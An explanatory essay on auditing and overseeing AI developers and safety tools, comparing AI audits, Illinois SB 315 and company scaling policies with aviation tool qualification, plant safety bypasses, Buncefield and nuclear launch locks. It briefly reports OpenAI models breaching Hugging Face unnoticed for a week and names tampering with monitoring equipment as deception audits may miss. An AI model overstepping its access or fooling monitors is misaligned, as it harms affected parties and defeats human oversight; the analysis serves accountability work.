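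Accountability can reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors in relying on the aid than the other students.

Whether to judge people on their process or their results is less clear. Earlier experiments mostly favoured process, because people who worry about results may cling to a failing plan. But *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the opposite from a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. Forecasters judged on their accuracy did better than those judged on their process, and the gap grew over time, though those judged on process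 were better at sharing useful knowledge.

The forecasters in that tournament learned how events turned out and could adjust. An approver who never learns whether a refusal was right can't be held accountable for outcomes, so an audit has to examine the process. The research suggests asking for reasons before the decision and keeping the auditor's preferences private. It gives much less reason to expect a benefit from asking a developer to explain each of 60 approvals in an afternoon, since the developer will probably paste in the same sentence every time.

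### Records that show who decided but not whether they were right

In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against legal, technical and ethical standards throughout its life. They distinguish this from transparency, the availability of information about the system, and from explainability, people's ability to understand how it reaches its outputs. A company might publish a long description of a model but keep no record of what the model did on a given day. An auditor may be able to assess a model that nobody fully understands if there are good records of its data, tests, versions and actions.

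Keeping such records takes time, and Verma and colleagues report that developers often treat documentation as optional in a fast-moving industry. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems. A company's own auditors can examine the records and find problems during development, but outsiders seldom see their results and have little reason to trust them. External auditors are more credible, but if they arrive after the product's release, some of the harm may already have spread.

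A record can contain enough information to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the process behind it was appropriate, a distinction Solozobov (2026) draws in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a bank's fraud model scores a payment 0.72, and the bank reviews only payments that score 0.75 or more. The payment goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. An auditor can reproduce the decision exactly from the score, the threshold and the model's version. But to judge whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that kind of payment, the auditor also needs to know why the bank chose it.

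The same gap affects human approvals. A log can show that a named manager approved a payment at 3.14 p.m., but Solozobov acknowledges that it can't show whether the scrutiny was real or a formality. Seeded tests can help to tell the two apart.

AI agents make decisions harder to reconstruct. Solozobov checked four kinds of system for six types of evidence that a complete record should contain, such as the logic of the decision and any human override. Simple rule-based systems supplied five of the six by design. Systems in which several AI agents divide up a task supplied none in full, because the decision, the evidence and the responsibility are spread among agents and outside services. This was one researcher's analysis of his own framework, and he did not test it on working systems. Still, if one agent chooses the files, another writes the command and a third runs it, nobody can tell from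 a log of the third agent's actions why those files were chosen.

### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

An auditor also needs access to the company behind the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts check leading AI developers' safety and security claims, using information the public can't see. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. A test of one model could give a reassuring result while the company takes risks elsewhere.

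Their proposal, from January 2026, has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, mostly from outside, and relies heavily on the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
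| 2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Has continuing access for years to all models, major decisions and relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4, very high | Verifies hardware and tamper-evident logs continuously, with several independent teams and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

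Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they judged the first achievable immediately and expected the second to become feasible by about mid-2026. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They roughly estimate that an audit at the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, one at the second about $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

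An audit adds more at the second level than at the first. At the first level, the auditor mostly takes the company's word that it follows its release procedure. At the second, the auditor looks at the records of actual releases, but still assumes that the sampled records are representative and that the company is not actively lying.

A finding can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. They also propose combining occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring, and having a separate body check the auditors.

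The proposal addresses the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, but only partly at the lower levels. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and, at the second level, wait before moving between auditing and industry. The company under audit could still pay for the audit at the first two levels, but not from the third level up. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows, though the paper openly describes what such audits can't detect.

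### Illinois's SB 315 and the White House accord

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether they have substantially complied with the Act, explain any failures and recommend improvements. They then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

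Under the text that the Illinois Senate passed, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribery, but in Gujarat the hope of being hired again was enough to sway auditors. The Senate text doesn't require random assignment of auditors or routine repeats of their work, so it is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

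The law's supporters can reply that AI auditors will have more to lose, because they will have few customers and a lot of publicity, and the lead auditor must sign the report. An auditor who certifies a developer shortly before a disaster could lose its whole business. But accounting firms face the same risk, and some have still approved false accounts for important clients.

People also disagree about whether anyone can do the audits. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* also quotes Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, who replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms already have the necessary skills. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. A column in The Korea Times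 (2026) praised the audit requirement but said the question of who would perform the audits was unanswered.

TechNet's objection is stronger for some parts of an audit than for others. An auditor can check whether a developer ran a test that its framework promised, but deciding whether the test was good enough takes judgement. The developer also writes the framework and sets its own thresholds, so it could pass the audit by keeping modest promises.

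The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks whether the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

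If the internal team, the external auditor and the board committee all work from the company's own list of dangers, they will share any gaps in it. An external auditor free to look beyond that list would reduce this risk more than another committee would.

### Audits without sanctions

People have less reason to change their behaviour if nothing happens after an audit finds a problem. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes another trial in Gujarat, in which the regulator inspected a randomly chosen group of plants about twice as often as the others. These plants improved their compliance only slightly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to targeting, because the regulator saved its severe penalties for extreme polluters, while the extra, randomly assigned inspections mostly found plants that were only moderately over the limit, whose owners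 could expect little more than a letter.

Certificate authorities face a much more serious threat, because their certificates become almost worthless when a browser stops trusting them, as happened to DigiNotar and Symantec. Browser makers don't have to win a court case first, and website owners can switch to another authority. This threat probably explains part of the success of public certificate logs, so copying the logs without the power to exclude offenders may work less well.

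Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act. Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer covered by the audit duty, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the largest it is far less. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second level costs about as much as the maximum fine for a first failure to hire an auditor. A developer considering only money might therefore see little reason to commission a thorough audit. Bad publicity, investors and insurers may add to the pressure to commission one, and the fines could accumulate if the attorney general treated each failure as a separate violation.

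The accord relies on each company's board to act on what the auditor finds. A board committee can delay a release or dismiss an executive, which would cost the company far more than a fine in Illinois. But its members also have a duty to the company, and delaying a profitable model may be hardest to justify to shareholders when the only evidence against it is an auditor's opinion.

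## How safety tools are qualified, changed and switched off

Aircraft and car makers face a smaller version of the auditor's problem whenever engineers use one program to write or check another. Nobody has time to repeat all of the tool's work by hand, so these industries use a formal process, called tool qualification, to decide how much of it may go unchecked.

### A compiler and a code generator

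DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and a companion document, DO-330, covers the tools engineers use to produce that software. According to *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013), the committee behind both documents wanted to encourage automated tools because they can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis, on the condition that a tool be at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces. Aviation therefore rejects the ceiling claim for such analysis, but expects evidence for each tool.

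How much evidence a tool needs depends on what it could get wrong and whether anyone would notice. A compiler turns source code into instructions a processor can run, so a faulty one could put an error into a flight computer. However, the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that compilers normally need no qualification, because engineers test the finished program and that also tests the compiler's output. An automatic code generator, which turns engineers' diagrams into source code, needs a great deal of evidence if nobody compares the code with the diagrams. For the most critical software, it then has to meet all 76 of DO-330's objectives. It would need no qualification if somebody independently verified its output.

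Most qualified tools have to meet only 14 objectives, and their makers don't have to show how they developed the tools. These tools examine the software without changing it, so they can miss an error but can't add one. The table combines levels from Pothon and Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools. Level 1 requires the most evidence and level 5 the least.

| What the tool could do | Software whose failure could be catastrophic (A) | B | C | Less serious (D) |
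|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the flight software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers have also dropped another check because of the tool | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error, with the other checks still in place | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The middle row describes a situation that also arises with coding agents. DO-178C relies on several successive checks, each of which may catch what the others miss. If engineers trust a tool enough to skip a different check, errors have one less chance of being caught, so the tool has to meet a higher standard on critical software. By the same logic, Claude Code's classifier should need stronger evidence when a developer has stopped reading prompts because of it than when it works alongside a careful reviewer.

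### Thirty-seven tools in a car project

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, gives more credit for checks elsewhere in the process. Engineers first ask whether a tool error could introduce a fault into a safety-related part of the car or leave one undetected. If it could, they rate their confidence that something would prevent or catch the error. According to Siemens's summary, the tool needs further qualification only if that confidence is medium or low. The qualification methods then depend on how dangerous a failure of the car part would be.

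*ISO 26262 – Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, by Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, applied these rules to 37 tools from a real automotive project. With the project's existing checks, 11 tools needed qualification. After the team added more checks, only one tool did. Most of the added checks, such as having a user inspect a log of every instruction to the compiler, took little effort.

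Some checks share an error with the tool they check. If a compiler damages the car's software, tests that compare its results with known answers will probably reveal the fault. But the same compiler also builds the test program, and if it damages that, the test may pass faulty software. Slotosch and colleagues suggest repeating the tests with a different compiler, but warn that two compilers may contain the same bought-in component for reading source code.

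Avoiding qualification also depends on people. Inspecting a tool's log can excuse the tool from qualification, but after a hundred uneventful logs the user may only glance at the next one. Slotosch and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that developed software for this analysis, had the tools' users review whether each check was feasible. Planting a wrong instruction in the log to see whether the user catches it would give better evidence that the check works.

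Qualification also does little to show whether engineers chose the right requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements, as with the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor. This supports the limited version of the ceiling claim, since aviation has made its checking very reliable and its remaining failures come from the judgements behind the requirements.

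### Assessors, changes and bypasses

Industrial plants need rules for the years after installation too, because people repair, adjust and disconnect their safety systems. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to refineries, chemical works and similar plants. Both divide automatic safety functions into levels by how often they may fail. A function that rarely has to act may fail up to one in ten times it is needed at the lowest level, and up to one in 10,000 at the highest.

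The standards also set conditions for the people around the function:

- Someone independent has to assess it. Under IEC 61508, this can be another person where the stakes are low, but should be a separate organisation at the highest level. IEC 61511 requires at least one senior, competent assessor from outside the design team.
- Before staff change the function, including the setting at which it acts, they have to analyse the effect on safety and obtain authorisation. They then repeat the affected design and testing steps.
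- Staff may bypass the function to test or repair it, but only with authorisation, a visible indication, an entry in a log and a limit on how long the bypass lasts. Other measures have to control the risk in the meantime.

The time limit matters because even a short bypass can outweigh the function's own failures. If the function fails with probability *p* when needed and staff bypass it for a share *b* of the year, without any substitute, the overall failure probability is

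*b* + (1 − *b*) × *p*.

If a safety function fails one time in 1,000, bypassing it for just under nine hours a year doubles the risk of failure. A bypass left on by mistake for 30 days raises that risk to about one in 12. These figures treat danger as equally likely at any hour, but staff often bypass functions during start-up, when a plant is less stable, so the true risk may be higher.

A "don't ask again" rule in a coding agent is also a bypass, and it stays in the settings until someone removes it. An expiry date and a visible list of active exceptions would both be easy improvements.

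### The missing padlock at Buncefield

In the early hours of 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. The tank's gauge stuck, so the level shown in the control room stopped rising while the tank kept filling, and the alarms that relied on the gauge did not sound. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work. The tank overflowed, and the petrol vapour exploded just after six o'clock. The explosion injured 43 people and destroyed much of the depot.

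The switch had a test lever, which a padlock had to hold in its working position. Without the padlock, the lever could drop and disable the switch. According to *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the official account by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, the people who installed and operated the switch did not understand this. The installers thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and left it off.

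The gauge had also stuck 14 times in the three and a half months before the accident. Staff worked around this instead of treating it as a sign that the depot was relying on its last safeguard. The stuck gauge would not have led to an accident if the switch had worked.

A bypass log would probably not have prevented the explosion, because a log contains only the bypasses people know about, and nobody had decided to bypass the switch. Change control could have helped by making someone ask how the new type of switch was different and whether it still worked after each test. The switch could have stopped the flow, but human mistakes in fitting and maintaining it left it useless.

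### A valid code and a sound order

Nuclear weapons show that strict control over a tool may not improve decisions about using it. A permissive action link is a lock inside a weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, starting with weapons in Europe, to guard against theft and unauthorised use by an officer or an ally.

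The lock on a nuclear weapon can establish only that someone has the code, not that using the weapon is wise. In the United States, the president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and the officers who receive the order check that it is authentic. Two officers have to act together to launch a land-based missile, but both make the same check. If the president orders a strike after misreading a radar warning, the codes will still match, and both officers can do their jobs perfectly without catching the mistake.

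In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Expecting officers to carry out orders without judging them made sense for a system that has to act within minutes, because an officer who stops to judge each order may block a justified one. But it also means that authorised launches can be no more reliable than the president's judgement, however good the locks are.

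The people in charge of a lock may also weaken it to avoid delay. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had for years set the code for a similar lock on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which would have removed the lock's protection. The Air Force has denied this.

He and Yu's signed certificates for AI agents have the same limit. A valid signature can show that a proposed change went through the required checks, but not that the policy behind those checks is wise.

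### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

AI developers write their own limits on what they may build and release. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a capability threshold, and the company pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't provide them in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

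The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had been less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Government action had been slow. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

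Williams and Freund add a reason that applies directly to self-governed tools. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This could have misled the public about the risk.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports and a published list of nonbinding safety goals. It still commits to delaying development in two situations involving models that could dramatically speed up research: when it has a clear lead over every competitor, and when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk.

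Critics disagreed about how much had changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had largely replaced hard commitments with "reasonable-to-us arguments", though he preferred an open change to a quiet one just before a release. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic could always revise the policy, including when competitors made no similar commitments. Williams and Freund agree that the old version contained such an escape clause, but say Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding. They fear other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the new reports, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". They still came to see the revision more favourably, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

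Their best argument concerns the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could relax them if other developers did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopted the old rule, they could all keep strong safeguards, since nobody would have a reason to relax them. If they all adopted the new one, they could stay at the weaker safeguards, each waiting for the rest, and a regulator or a developer with a clear lead would have to move first.

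### Who may change the threshold

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic removed the lower threshold to avoid crossing it, and Anthropic had already committed to reporting on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models. But a process engineer who wanted to raise an alarm setting as the reading approached it would have to convince an independent assessor.

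Anthropic has revised its thresholds several more times. It clarified the one for automated research in April and July, and changed the one for new chemical and biological weapons in May. Under the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the research threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up progress but other factors were slowing it down, so that the overall rate did not rise. Unlike an undocumented bypass, these changes are published with a log of differences, and some of them make the wording more precise.

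The same two people, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer, still propose changes to the policy and decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board approves policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must both approve a risk report if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer.

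| Safeguard | Who sets the limit | Who applies it | Who outside the organisation can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool on an aircraft project | Aviation standards, with a level that depends on the tool's use | Aircraft maker | Aviation regulator |
| Automatic shutdown at a chemical plant | Plant operator, under industry standards | Operator's staff | Safety regulator |
| Capability threshold in Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody, under the policy itself |

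### OpenAI calls Astra critical

OpenAI's framework faced a similar test in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical, its highest cybersecurity threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. A model meets the Critical threshold if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human help. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

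The release went ahead despite the designation, but with restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on the general version might flag legitimate work as misuse. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user might then have to review the flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, during development, OpenAI had also begun isolating test environments, restricting network access and strengthening the encryption of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

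OpenAI declared that its own product had crossed the company's most serious threshold, and accepted limits that will annoy some customers, so self-written thresholds can influence what a developer does. But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the evaluations, interpreted them and decided which restrictions were sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting the whole framework as its models approached the top level.

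That rewriting came after OpenAI models other than Astra breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later, and paused new model training for two weeks while it added monitoring and improved the isolation of its tests. OpenAI exercised operating judgement in pausing, but only after the harm. A capability threshold gives no protection if the company doesn't know what its model is doing.

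### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment.

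Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer receives a nearly unredacted risk report and has 30 days to comment publicly. This review starts only after the report is finished. An evaluator embedded in the company could watch the tests as they happen, ask about results that don't appear in the report, and object before the company announces a release date.

But working on site can make an evaluator less independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and it limits how long each may stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the staff. These inspectors work for a regulator that can order a plant to shut down, whereas an evaluator embedded at an AI company has only the access and powers the company grants, unless a law or contract adds more. The commitment would be worth much more if evaluators could publish their disagreements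 and the company could not dismiss them for doing so.

### Who guards the guardians?

Evaluators can also be wrong, which raises an old objection. A gate depends on whoever writes its rules. An auditor can check that person and a regulator can check the auditor, but then somebody has to check the regulator. The chain either continues for ever or ends with someone whom nobody checks. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, and von Neumann's machine had the same problem with its last component. On this view, adding supervisors only changes whose judgement limits the gate's reliability.

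The reply is that three bodies can check one another in a ring, so that none of them is at the top. James Madison made a similar argument for the US Constitution in 1788, saying that each branch of government should have the means and motives to resist the others. Rahman's scheme, in which a manager secretly plants faults, also removes the need for an endless series of monitors.

Suppose a developer, an auditor and a regulator each fail at their job 10% of the time, independently. If the regulator is at the top of a stack, nobody notices its failures, so the chance of an unnoticed failure is 10%. If the developer can expose the regulator's failures, for example in court, the chance falls to 1%, because both have to fail at once.

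A ring can still fail through collusion. Its failure rate also can't fall below the rate of failures caused by mistaken beliefs that all three bodies share, and the same limit applies to a developer and a tool. Each body also needs some power over the one it checks. Browser makers can stop trusting a certificate authority, and website owners can search the public logs without the authority's permission. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests they had run on each other's models. This was a kind of mutual check, but neither company could make the other act on the results.

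Several rules in Anthropic's policy give more people a chance to notice a mistake. At least 200 employees must receive each full risk report, and staff can report violations anonymously. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. These checks are all within one company, though, so a mistaken belief shared by most of its staff could still go unnoticed.

### Where the engineering comparisons fail

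Industrial safeguards work partly because their hazards stay much the same. Petrol burns the same way today as it did in 2005, and engineers can design for the highest level a tank could reach. AI developers are trying to set limits for abilities that change during measurement. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of biological risk, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are. The hazard also depends on where customers use a general-purpose model, and the developer often doesn't know where that is.

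A plant's engineers can also estimate how often a valve will stick, because they have records from thousands of similar valves. Nobody has comparable records for a model that is three months old, and past results may not help much if attackers learn from each failed attempt. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) notes that conventional safety arguments rely on showing that a system behaves predictably, and that AI therefore needs different arguments. The guidance still recommends careful control of changes to data, models and third-party code, which an AI developer can adopt now even if it can't calculate a failure rate.

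The biggest difference is legal. An aircraft maker can't exempt itself from certification, and British courts fined five companies over Buncefield. California, New York and the EU have begun to require AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but developers still choose many of the thresholds in those frameworks. Illinois will also require audits. Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.
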